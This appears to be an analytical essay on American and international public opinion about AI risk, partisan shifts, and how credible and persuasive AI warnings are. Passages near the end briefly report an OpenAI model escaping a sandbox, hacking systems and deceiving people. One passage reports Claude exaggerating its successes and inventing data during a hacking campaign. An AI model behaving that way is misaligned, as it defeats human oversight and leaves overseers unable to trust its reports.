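Two people can watch the same chatbot fail and draw opposite conclusions about how dangerous AI is. One might decide that such clumsy software could never threaten anybody, while the other worries because her hospital has just bought something similar. If many people split this way, the gap between advertised capability and observed failure could divide the public over AI risk as well as lowering its trust.

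### Capable or not, dangerous or not

How capable AI is and how dangerous it is are separate questions, and people can reasonably hold any combination of answers.

| | AI is dangerous | AI is not very dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI is very capable | It could break into banks or replace most office workers | It will help to cure diseases, and people will keep it under control |
| AI is not very capable | Employers and officials will let it make decisions that it gets wrong | It is a fad |

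The claims that AI barely works and that it is dangerous are compatible, because the harm a system does depends partly on how much people let it do. Suppose a benefits office tries a program that gets 40% of cases wrong. The staff notice and stop using it after 100 cases and 40 errors. A better program gets only 5% wrong, so the office lets it decide 10,000 cases, and it makes 500 errors. The better program does more harm because the office trusted it with more cases. Exaggerated advertising can add to this danger by encouraging people to hand over more than a system can manage.

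A visible failure is weak evidence that AI can't yet do harm that takes great skill, and stronger evidence that it will do harm if someone puts it in charge.

Few surveys measure both beliefs. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, come close with a web survey of 2,519 adults from October 2025. In it, 53% said they had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. Asked about generative AI, 52.8% disagreed that it could make the right decisions without human supervision, and 79.0% thought it at least somewhat risky for society. The researchers didn't publish how these answers overlap, but the last two must overlap by at least

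52.8% + 79.0% − 100% = 31.8%.

So between nearly a third and 53% of respondents doubted AI's judgement and also saw some risk in it. However, "somewhat risky" was the middle of five answers, and only 40% chose one of the two higher ones. That is too few to guarantee that any of them also doubted AI's judgement.

### Spread, clustering and alignment

People use "polarised" to mean at least three things: that opinions are widely spread, that they cluster into two camps with few people in between, or that they align, either with each other or with membership of a group such as a political party. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions form and change, traces the usual distinctions to a 1996 paper by the sociologist Paul DiMaggio and colleagues.

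Suppose 100 people in each of two towns rate AI's danger from 1 to 5. In the first town, 8 people choose 1, 18 choose 2, 48 choose 3, 18 choose 4 and 8 choose 5. In the second, half choose 2 and half choose 4. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is exactly 1 in both towns, but only the second has two camps. Even those camps may be unrelated to party. They would match party completely if everyone who chose 4 were a Democrat and everyone who chose 2 a Republican, but not at all if each party split evenly between the two ratings.

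One common measure of clustering is the bimodality coefficient,

(skewness² + 1) / kurtosis,

where skewness describes how lopsided the answers are and kurtosis how much of their variation comes from extreme ones. It is 0.34 for the first town and 1 for the second, and a value above about 0.56 suggests two camps. For alignment, one can compare the difference between two groups' averages with the overall spread. *SimPol* (2026), a study of polarisation in European countries, adds that a population is more polarised when its groups are of similar size.

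### Do opinions of AI form two camps?

The most useful data come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a probability survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July. The table shows, in per cent, how they expected AI to affect the United States over the next ten years. Heavy users are those who had used AI "many times" or almost every day in the past month.

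| Group | Very positive | Somewhat positive | Equal | Somewhat negative | Very negative | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All adults | 8 | 10 | 35 | 18 | 21 | 8 |
| Democrats | 5 | 11 | 35 | 19 | 22 | 8 |
| Republicans | 11 | 11 | 34 | 17 | 19 | 7 |
| Ages 18–29 | 4 | 6 | 34 | 17 | 30 | 9 |
| Ages 65 and over | 8 | 13 | 37 | 16 | 14 | 12 |
| No AI use in past month | 2 | 6 | 22 | 20 | 34 | 15 |
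| Heavy users | 16 | 13 | 37 | 16 | 13 | 5 |

For all adults, excluding those who weren't sure, the bimodality coefficient is about 0.45, which is below the usual threshold for a split into two camps. Answers cluster slightly at "very negative", which more people chose than "somewhat negative", but there is no matching cluster at the positive end.

A second survey, Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026), had similar results. 79% of respondents chose one of the three middle answers, 13% strongly disagreed that the benefits outweigh the risks, and 8% strongly agreed. The coefficient is about 0.48.

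Opinions of AI risk also seem less spread out than political opinions in general. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and Britain. On seven-point scales, the standard deviation was 1.32 for perceived AI risk and 1.89 for left-right political position. The risk score averages four questions, which lowers its standard deviation, but correcting for that raises it only to about 1.6.

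Scoring the answers in Annenberg's table from 1 for "very negative" to 5 for "very positive" gives an overall standard deviation of 1.2 points. Democrats and Republicans differ by 0.2 points on average, the youngest and oldest groups by 0.5, and heavy users and non-users by 1.0. Party accounts for only about 1% of the variation in Democrats' and Republicans' answers.

Whether someone uses AI predicts their opinion much better. As in the surveys of trust, heavy users are more positive, and the survey can't show whether using AI improves people's opinion of it or a better opinion leads them to use it more.

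### Experts, age groups and countries

The gap between experts and the public is far wider than the gap between the political parties. In 2024 surveys collected by Stanford HAI, 73% of AI experts and 23% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. For the economy, the figures were 69% and 21%. The experts had written for or presented at AI conferences, so most had presumably chosen the field because they thought well of it.

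The public and the experts disagreed less on some other questions. 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, as did 39% of the experts, while only 19% of the experts expected more jobs. Few people in either group thought AI would be good for elections (11% of experts and 9% of the public).

A separate set of forecasts suggests that the public's fear of AI doesn't come from expecting more of it than experts do. When the two groups disagreed about future capabilities, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. Its median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 10% of American working hours by 2030, compared with 18% for the experts. The public was, however, more confident than the experts that AI would solve a major mathematical problem. On average, then, the public is closer than the experts to the "not very capable but dangerous" corner of the two-by-two table.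 These averages come from different surveys, so they don't establish that the same individuals held both beliefs.

Young adults use AI more than older people and worry more about it. Eom and colleagues found that 57% of people aged 18 to 25 thought AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over. But in a May 2026 poll (YouGov, 2026), young adults were more likely than older ones to believe both that AI's economic gains would benefit everyone and that it would replace jobs they depended on, so a single scale from optimist to pessimist would hide this mix of views.

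Attitudes across countries also don't fit on a single scale from optimism to worry. Stanford HAI reports that across the 30 countries in a yearly Ipsos survey, the share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while the share who said these products made them nervous also rose, to 52%. In India, nervousness rose by 14 points and excitement by 2. Countries differ more over whether anyone can be trusted to manage AI. In Singapore, 81% trusted their government to regulate it responsibly, 50 points more than in the United States.

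### What the parties disagree about

American parties matter here because they often absorb new issues. Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *What Societies Are Polarized About*, measured how closely people's views on social questions matched their views on economic ones. The median correlation across 96 countries was 0.01, and the United States had the highest, at 0.54. Where views on different issues are already linked, views on a new issue may soon become linked to them too.

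The gap between advertised capability and observed failure has divided people only slightly over AI's overall effect. Gottfried and colleagues found that 19% of Republicans and 14% of Democrats expected AI to have a positive effect on society, while 37% of Republicans and 43% of Democrats expected a negative one. Men and women differed more, with 22% of men and 11% of women expecting a positive effect.

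Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 2023, but the parties were level by 2025, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). On questions about whom to trust, the parties have since switched positions. The table gives percentages from late 2024 and mid-2026 for Rutgers, and from August 2024 and February 2026 for Gottfried and colleagues.

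| Question | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident in AI to act in the public interest (Rutgers) | 56 | 44 | 45 | 56 |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI (Gottfried and colleagues) | 54 | 74 | 70 | 61 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Gottfried and colleagues) | 59 | 65 | 60 | 53 |

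The Rutgers researchers used a non-random online sample, but the other two rows come from a probability survey and show the same pattern.

The change of president in January 2025 is a better explanation than a change in the products, which is unlikely because Democrats and Republicans use chatbots at almost the same rate (50% and 49%). CCCR, a research centre at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, found that Democrats and Republicans it had surveyed in October 2024 had largely swapped their views of the economy by spring 2026, while independents' views had barely changed (CCCR, 2026).

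Republicans and Democrats also differ in their views of particular companies. In a reputation survey published by Axios (2026), Republicans' rating of OpenAI was 1 point above Democrats' in 2024 and 12 points above in 2026. The gap for Anthropic was 1 point, even though the company had quarrelled publicly with the Trump administration.

Democrats and Republicans agree on several questions of AI policy. Rutgers found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritize human control of AI, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They differed more over the environment and competition with other countries. When asked which party would handle AI better, 39% of respondents trusted neither, a larger share than trusted either party.

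Competition with China may divide people who agree about the danger of AI. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

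Some recent polls suggest that the parties are starting to disagree about the risk itself. In October 2025, Eom and colleagues found almost no difference, with 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans calling AI very or extremely risky for society. In September 2026, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. The gap over whether AI is developing too fast was 9 points in YouGov's May poll and 22 points in Labow's September poll. The questions and samples differ, so part of the change may not be real, but both September polls found gaps of more than 20 points, which suggests that some of it is.

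For now, American opinion on AI is closer to broad unease than to a split between two camps. Most people see some risk, few are enthusiastic, and majorities in both parties want strict rules. People disagree about what to fear most, whom to trust with AI and what to give up for safety. If the September figures hold, party affiliation will soon predict how seriously someone takes AI risk much better than it did a year ago.

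### Group loyalty or experience?

Cultural cognition, a theory from Yale law professor Dan Kahan, would explain such a change. According to the theory, people tend to adopt the beliefs about risk that prevail in the groups they identify with. One person's opinion of nuclear power or AI has almost no effect on what happens, so being wrong does that person little harm, whereas disagreeing with friends and colleagues can do a lot.

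Kahan and colleagues tested the idea on an unfamiliar technology in *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009). Americans who knew nothing about nanotechnology had similar views of it whatever their social outlook. When the researchers gave people the same balanced information about its risks and benefits, those who favoured free enterprise and traditional authority became more positive, while those who favoured equality and collective action became more negative.

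People who simply learn from experience should react differently when they see a product fail. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a Republican is 60% sure an AI system is reliable and a Democrat is 40% sure. Both see it make an error that a reliable system would make 20% of the time and an unreliable one 60%. The table shows how sure each should then be, and what happens if the Republican instead explains the error away because his friends like the company.

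| | Republican | Democrat | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the error | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| After it, if both learn from it | 33% | 18% | 15 points |
| After it, if the Republican explains it away | 60% | 18% | 42 points |

However, the gap can widen without group loyalty. If the two sides had started at 95% and 50%, honest learning would have taken them to 86% and 25%, and the gap would have grown from 45 points to 61. Better evidence of group loyalty would be the two sides moving in opposite directions after the same event, or judging the same error differently depending on whose product it was.

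By that standard, the way Democrats and Republicans switched places on confidence in AI looks more like party loyalty than learning. The switch also took less than two years, which is too fast for people's basic outlook on society to have changed, so they were probably taking cues from their parties' leaders. The figures for confidence in the government are weaker evidence of party loyalty, because a Democrat who thought the Biden administration would regulate AI well and the Trump administration would not may have been judging two different governments.

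Other opinions have moved as we would expect if people were learning. Baldassarri and Bearman quote an older finding that different groups' policy preferences "generally move in parallel with each other". Views on data centres did so between Annenberg's surveys in early 2026 and that summer, when opposition to building them nearby rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Nearly all the respondents took part in both surveys, so a change in who answered can't explain the rise.

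The pattern a product failure produces probably depends on whether the failure has a political meaning. Walking to a car wash is not a partisan issue, so people of any politics can recognise that error and learn from it. But if a chatbot gives a disputed answer about immigration or a president, cultural cognition predicts that people on opposing political sides would disagree about whether the product had failed.

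## What makes a warning about AI risk believable

A company that has tested its own AI model knows much more about the model's dangers than the public does, and it may profit if people believe its warnings. People who ignore everything the company says about risk avoid being misled by it, but they also miss the true warnings. They need a way to judge how strong the evidence from a particular statement or act is. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in job applicants, sellers and advisers.

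### Cheap talk and costly signals

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed cheap talk, meaning messages that the sender gives up nothing to send. One party knows something and sends a message about it, and the other then makes a decision that affects them both. They showed that such messages can carry some information, but become vaguer as the parties' interests diverge and eventually carry none.

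Suppose that a model's danger can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and that a regulator wants precautions that match the danger. The company wants precautions that are stronger by an amount b, perhaps because strict rules would keep out competitors. If the regulator took exact figures at face value, the company would add b to each one, so the regulator can't rely on exact figures. The words "low" and "high" can still mean something if the line between them falls where the company has no preference between the two, which is at

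dividing line = 1/2 − 2b.

If b is 0.1, the line between "low" and "high" is at 0.3. The regulator sets precautions at 0.15, the middle of the low range, if the company says "low", and at 0.65 if it says "high". A company whose model is at exactly 0.3 wants precautions of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so it has no reason to lie. But "high" covers 70% of all models, so the regulator learns little from it. If b is 0.25, the line is at zero, every company says "high", and the regulator learns nothing.

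AI warnings are harder to interpret than this example because the regulator may not know whether the company gains more from alarm, which might attract investors, or from reassurance, which might discourage legislation.

Michael Spence studied acts instead of words in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, able workers are worth 2 to an employer and other workers are worth 1, but employers can't tell them apart. One unit of education costs an able person 0.5 and anyone else 1. If employers pay 2 to everyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, an able person spends 0.75 to gain 1. The others would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain, so they don't. Education then identifies the able workers even if it teaches them nothing.

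An act is a credible signal only if someone would be unlikely to do it when the claim behind it is false. Spending a lot of money on a warning is therefore not enough to make it credible, because a company that spends $100 million on advertisements about the dangers of AI spends the same amount whether or not the dangers are real.

Suppose that delaying a new model would cost a company $200 million in sales. The company expects lawsuits and repairs to cost $300 million if it releases a dangerous model and $10 million if it releases a safe one. Only a company that believes its model is dangerous would choose the delay. But if the delay also brings in $250 million through publicity and investment, the company should delay even if it believes the model is safe, so outsiders learn nothing about the danger from the delay. People who call a delay fear-based marketing are in effect claiming that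 the publicity is worth that much.

### How far a warning should move a listener

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular danger is real. She also thinks the company behind the model would warn about it 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it were not. As in the earlier example of warnings that help sales, the company's warning should raise her estimate only to about 14%.

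An independent tester would warn 80% of the time about a real danger and 10% of the time about an imaginary one. After the tester's warning, she should put the chance at

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) ≈ 47%.

The rates in this example are invented. A warning's worth depends on how much more often the speaker gives it when the danger is real than when it is not. That ratio is 1.5 for the company and 8 for the tester, so the tester's warning is worth more, even though the tester misses more real dangers. If both warn independently, the chance that the danger is real rises to about 57%. If the tester only repeated what the company said, the tester's warning would add nothing.

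The company's silence would be more informative than its warning. If a company that warns so readily says nothing, the chance of danger falls from 10% to about 3%.

The American public seems to rank speakers in the same order, since far more people in Anthropic's survey trusted independent experts than trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI. But independence requires more than a different employer, because a tester who depends on the company for access or future contracts may have rates closer to the company's.

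### What speakers do to be believed

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) points out that discussions of signalling by AI developers usually cover only stated commitments. Outsiders can also learn from what an organisation does day to day and from practices such as agreeing to an audit. Commitments are hard to assess because the tasks involved are complex, and there may be nobody able to demand them.

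One solution is to turn companies' promises into a checklist and publish the scores, which makes it embarrassing to break a promise that was easy to make. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gives a company credit for reporting its safety evaluations only if they cover severe risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, and not just toxic or biased answers.

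A warning backed by **outside testing** requires the least guessing about a company's motives, because someone else has measured what the model can do. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's Astra models in 2026, it could have found that they were poor at hacking and that OpenAI's warning was exaggerated. Instead, it published a strong result, which gave regulators a reason to act against OpenAI. However, a company can often choose which models to submit and when. A frightening score also advertises the model's capability, though this doesn't make the score less accurate.

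Incident reports are harder to judge. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its coding agent, against about thirty organisations. Companies are usually reluctant to admit that criminals or spies used their products, and Anthropic included the unflattering detail that Claude had exaggerated its successes and sometimes invented data. But the report also depicted Claude as powerful enough to do most of the work in a spying campaign, and recommended using AI, which Anthropic sells, for defence. Some security researchers complained that the report left out the technical details they needed to check it.

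When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, it gave up the sales a general release would have brought in, while OpenAI was close to matching the model. That is the kind of cost Spence had in mind. But Anthropic also got a lot of publicity, and a company without enough computing power to serve everyone would have to ration a new model anyway. Outsiders can't see the lost sales, so they can't tell how much Anthropic sacrificed.

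A forecast with a date lets people keep score. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes the automation of AI research step by step and says when each step happens. Forecasters often score such predictions with the Brier score,

penalty = (forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who privately believes that an event has a 30% chance, and says so, can expect a penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If she says 80% to get attention, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.2² + 0.7 × 0.8² = 0.46. Exaggeration therefore costs a forecaster something, provided that somebody keeps score and that she cares about the result. The attention comes immediately, however, and the score may come years later. Evan Hubinger's 10% chance of extinction within ten years can hardly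 be scored at all, because nobody would be left to do it if the event happened, and survival is what the forecast itself makes most likely.

Finally, speakers can support **rules that bind them**. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group, to help counter a $125 million fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic can't get the money back, and it has made powerful opponents. Critics can reply that $20 million is a small sum for Anthropic, and that large firms can bear the cost of regulation more easily than small ones. Anthropic could answer the second objection by supporting a rule that would hurt it more than its main competitors.

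### Why people rejected the extinction statement

The theory assumes that listeners worry about the speaker's motives, but people may reject a warning for other reasons. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 Americans online and asked whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. It then classified the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed, allowing several reasons per answer.

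| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0 |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4 |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6 |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8 |
| AI has benefits | 8.8 |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0 |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9 |

Distrust of AI companies was not among the reported themes. This is some evidence against the idea that the public dismisses warnings mainly because they sound like advertising, but it isn't decisive. Respondents were reacting to a sentence, and anyone who didn't know which executives had signed it had no company to distrust. The survey also predates most of the events critics now cite, such as the restricted release of Mythos. And people's stated reasons may be rationalisations, as Rethink Priorities warned.

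The most common reason was other priorities, partly because the statement placed AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, which invited people to compare them. Many did, and many others brought up climate change. Respondents younger than the median age mentioned other priorities more often than older respondents did (43% compared with 28%).

"Not yet" is the reason most closely connected with failing products. Many respondents seemed to think that if AI can't cause extinction today, nobody needs to worry about it today. Someone who has just watched a chatbot fail has good evidence that AI can't cause extinction today, but concluding that nobody needs to worry also requires assuming that people would notice the danger in time and be able to stop it.

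### Which messages persuade

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, in a survey of 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about extinction came last. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

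The method measures which messages people prefer rather than whether they believe them. One message in every four must come last, even if all four are persuasive, and someone can accept that AI might kill everyone and still be more likely to sign a petition about her children's school. The choices are also hypothetical. In the team's focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, and the other two work for a campaign agency and a think tank.

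Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why warnings about extinction performed poorly. People push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond less to dangers they can't connect with their own lives. All three explanations come from research on other subjects, and the team acknowledges that nobody has tested them directly on warnings about AI.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a British trial from March 2026 in which the Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms, then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

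Jobs came first in the American test, which had no environmental theme, and well behind environmental harm in the British one, which is a reason not to treat either ranking as fixed. The essay supports its case by comparing the about 300 people who joined a London march organised by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, with the more than 1,800 who signed a petition against one proposed data centre in Pennsylvania. This comparison is weaker than it looks because signing is easier than marching and the petitioners had a specific local decision to influence.

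The two sources also differ on whether fear of losing control of AI has fallen. According to the essay, the Seismic Foundation found that such concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, citing the foundation's 2025 report, describe it as steady at around 60%. Until someone explains the difference, neither figure is good evidence that warnings of extinction have backfired.

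#### Specific warnings and vague ones

The notice under many chatbots, "AI can make mistakes", is true of every system, so it gives users no information about a particular one. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether more specific warnings work better for people who ask AI about their health. They randomly assigned 500 Americans to see either that notice alone (116 people) or a series of cards (384). Each card described one risk and gave an example of a bad answer to a health question.

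On a five-point scale, average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 among those who saw only the notice and 2.73 among those who read the cards. Cards about risks specific to health lowered trust more than cards about general risks, even though both used health examples. Some participants also read an explanation of how language models produce such errors, but the explanation made no significant difference.

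The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Average confidence was 3.85 among people who saw the cards and 3.97 among those who saw the notice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many participants concluded that they should check important information, but few said what they would check or how. People can follow a smoking warning by quitting, but a chatbot is often useful, so people warned about one still have to decide whether to rely on it each time they ask a question.

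The people who knew least about AI had trusted it most, and the cards brought their trust closer to that of better-informed people. This is a sign of improvement, but the experiment didn't measure whether anyone made better decisions afterward.

Some participants judged the warnings by their own experience. One wrote that the AI in the examples gave "substantially worse responses than any I have used", and another guessed that the difference came from paying $20 a month for ChatGPT. A warning, like an advertisement, can therefore lose credibility when the AI it describes doesn't match the AI people have used.

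#### Time to hear both sides

People may also need more time to be convinced by a warning than it takes to read a headline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard University event with a talk and a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe, if companies develop advanced AI unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who were less familiar with the subject changed their minds more.

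An audience that starts at 50% is not typical, since the median American in an earlier Rethink Priorities survey put the chance of extinction at 15%. There was also no comparison group, and attendees had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. Still, the result shows that an interested audience can hear objections to a warning without becoming less worried.

### Does the messenger matter?

If listeners follow the reasoning in the signalling example, the same words should persuade them more when the speaker has nothing to sell. The best experiment on whether it matters who delivers a message about AI is in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans either no text or a positive or negative text about AI's effect on the environment, from a scientist or a journalist. They found almost no difference between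 the two messengers, but both had little to gain.

Participants rated AI's environmental effect from −100 to 100, and those who read nothing averaged 8.5. The negative text lowered the rating by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist. The positive text raised it by about 20 points with either messenger. The choice of messenger made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes the team measured, people's interest in AI-enabled fridges.

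The source mattered somewhat more in an experiment on misinformation. Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, put warning labels on false information and told 2,049 participants that the label came from the social media platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI. All four labels reduced trust in the information, and the AI label worked slightly better than the others. Its advantage was clearest among people with little trust in news organisations and disappeared among those with a lot. The source of a warning may therefore matter most to people who already distrust the usual source. But the labels were about news, so the experiment shows only that people can find an AI believable as a judge of other people's claims.

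Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found warnings from AI executives fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In focus groups in July 2026, participants turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they heard it. The script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that make the technology, had warned of it.

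For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of a recent incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox (an isolated test environment), hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that future dangers no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering.

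This fits the theory well, since people don't have to take an executive's word for an incident that has already happened. But the test can't establish that the incident made the difference, because different people took part each time, Engagious gives no sample sizes, and it also changed other parts of the script. The revised script dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users didn't believe about themselves, and acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. The opposing script, which promised great advances in health, food production and the economy, also met with disbelief.

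Some campaigners have hired more familiar messengers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, had just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with another YouTube creator got 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of the science programme SciShow got 1.8 million. View counts don't show whether viewers believed the message, and those who notice the sponsorship have a reason to discount it. But a creator with a loyal audience, unlike an anonymous advertiser, has a reputation to lose.

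None of these experiments gave two groups the same warning about AI, with one group hearing it from a company and the other from an independent expert. That comparison is needed to test the signalling example.

### When the warned-of event doesn't happen

When someone warns of a danger that doesn't arrive, people may ignore their next warning. Disaster researchers call this the cry-wolf effect and have studied it most in weather warnings.

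False alarms are unavoidable, and a good warning system may produce many of them. A precaution is worth taking if

chance of harm > cost of the precaution / size of the harm it prevents.

If sheltering from a tornado would spare a family harm 100 times as bad as the trouble of sheltering, they should shelter whenever the chance of that harm is above 1%. Warnings issued at a 5% chance would be false alarms 19 times out of 20, and the family should still follow them. In the early 2010s, about three-quarters of American tornado warnings were false alarms.

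People can lose patience with false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that similar tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas of the United States where false alarms had been more common. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, used a regional survey to examine how false alarms might have this effect. People who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter. Their views of the warnings' accuracy depended partly on how accurate local warnings had been.

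A laboratory experiment found a smaller effect. Participants decided whether to salt roads against ice, with advice from a computer. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the standard version recommended salting 45 times, 29 of them unnecessarily (64%). A more cautious version recommended it 56 times, 38 of them unnecessarily (68%). Participants trusted the cautious version less and followed it less often, an effect the researchers called moderate. As the headline indicates, warnings worked best when they included the probability of freezing.

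A warning service can lose more trust by missing a disaster than by raising a false alarm. In 1976 the authorities in Guadeloupe evacuated tens of thousands of people from around the volcano La Soufrière, but the major eruption they feared never came. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* notes that later assessments considered the evacuation justified, while failures to warn before deadly eruptions in Colombia, Japan and New Zealand brought lasting criticism. It recommends presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do, rather than as predictions of an eruption. A briefing note by the UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) adds that the agencies involved can reduce scepticism by being open.

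#### Does this apply to AI?

A speaker whose warning doesn't come true should lose some credibility, and a listener can work out how much if the speaker gave a probability in advance. Suppose the listener is undecided between a speaker who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance by a certain date and a sceptic who gives it none. If the date passes without a catastrophe, her confidence in the speaker should fall only from 50% to 47%, because the speaker gave that outcome a 90% chance and the sceptic gave it 100%. If the speaker had given the catastrophe a 90% chance, her confidence should fall to 9%. Giving a probability in advance therefore protects an honest forecaster from an unfair loss of trust, but doesn't protect one who was overconfident.

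A tornado warning names a place and expires within hours, so people quickly learn whether it was right. Many AI warnings have no date and can't count as false alarms, which may protect the speaker but leaves listeners with nothing to learn from. People are also more likely to forgive a false alarm from the National Weather Service, which has no reason to exaggerate, than one from a company that sells the technology it warns about and may have profited from the alarm.

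OpenAI's mistaken fears about GPT-2 in 2019 still make warnings from other AI companies less believable, much as one weather agency's false alarms might damage trust in all the others. When the danger is new, people also lack a long record for judging whether a speaker is reliable. Weather research therefore provides stronger support for the advice to state probabilities than for any estimate of how much an AI false alarm would reduce trust.

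### What to say first

People who want action on AI risk disagree about where a warning should start. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that AI could cause a catastrophe, but would begin with jobs, children and relationships because people already care about them. They hope public pressure over these problems will lead to compulsory testing, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help against catastrophes. They admit the pressure might produce only small changes, such as age limits on chatbots. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites the precedent of Molly Russell, a British teenager who died after seeing harmful material online. Her father's campaign began with one family's loss, and the law that followed, the Online Safety Act, covers much more than harm to children.

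Others would start with present harms because they think fears of future danger are unfounded. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, none of its preconditions had appeared. It gives this, along with real harms such as job losses, as a reason to become more sceptical. But computers were far too weak for most of those sixty years, so believers and sceptics alike would have expected nothing to happen, and the long wait is little evidence for either side. The paper also listed "strategic misalignment" among the things that hadn't appeared, but the following summer the Hugging Face incident became known, in which an OpenAI model deceived people and broke out of a test.

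Listeners who hear only about AI's clumsy mistakes may also become more confident that the greater danger has not yet arrived. Message tests don't measure this drawback of leading with present failures.

People who favour leading with future capability can argue that a speaker who thinks extinction is the main danger should say so. If she talks about jobs because they do better in polls, and her listeners find out, they will learn that she chooses her words for effect, as many of them already suspect the companies do. The direct approach has had some success with politicians. A three-person team at ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly, according to the same essay, which argues against using extinction to mobilise the public.

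The usual objection to warnings about future AI risks is that they distract from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this in individuals, though it may be true of governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

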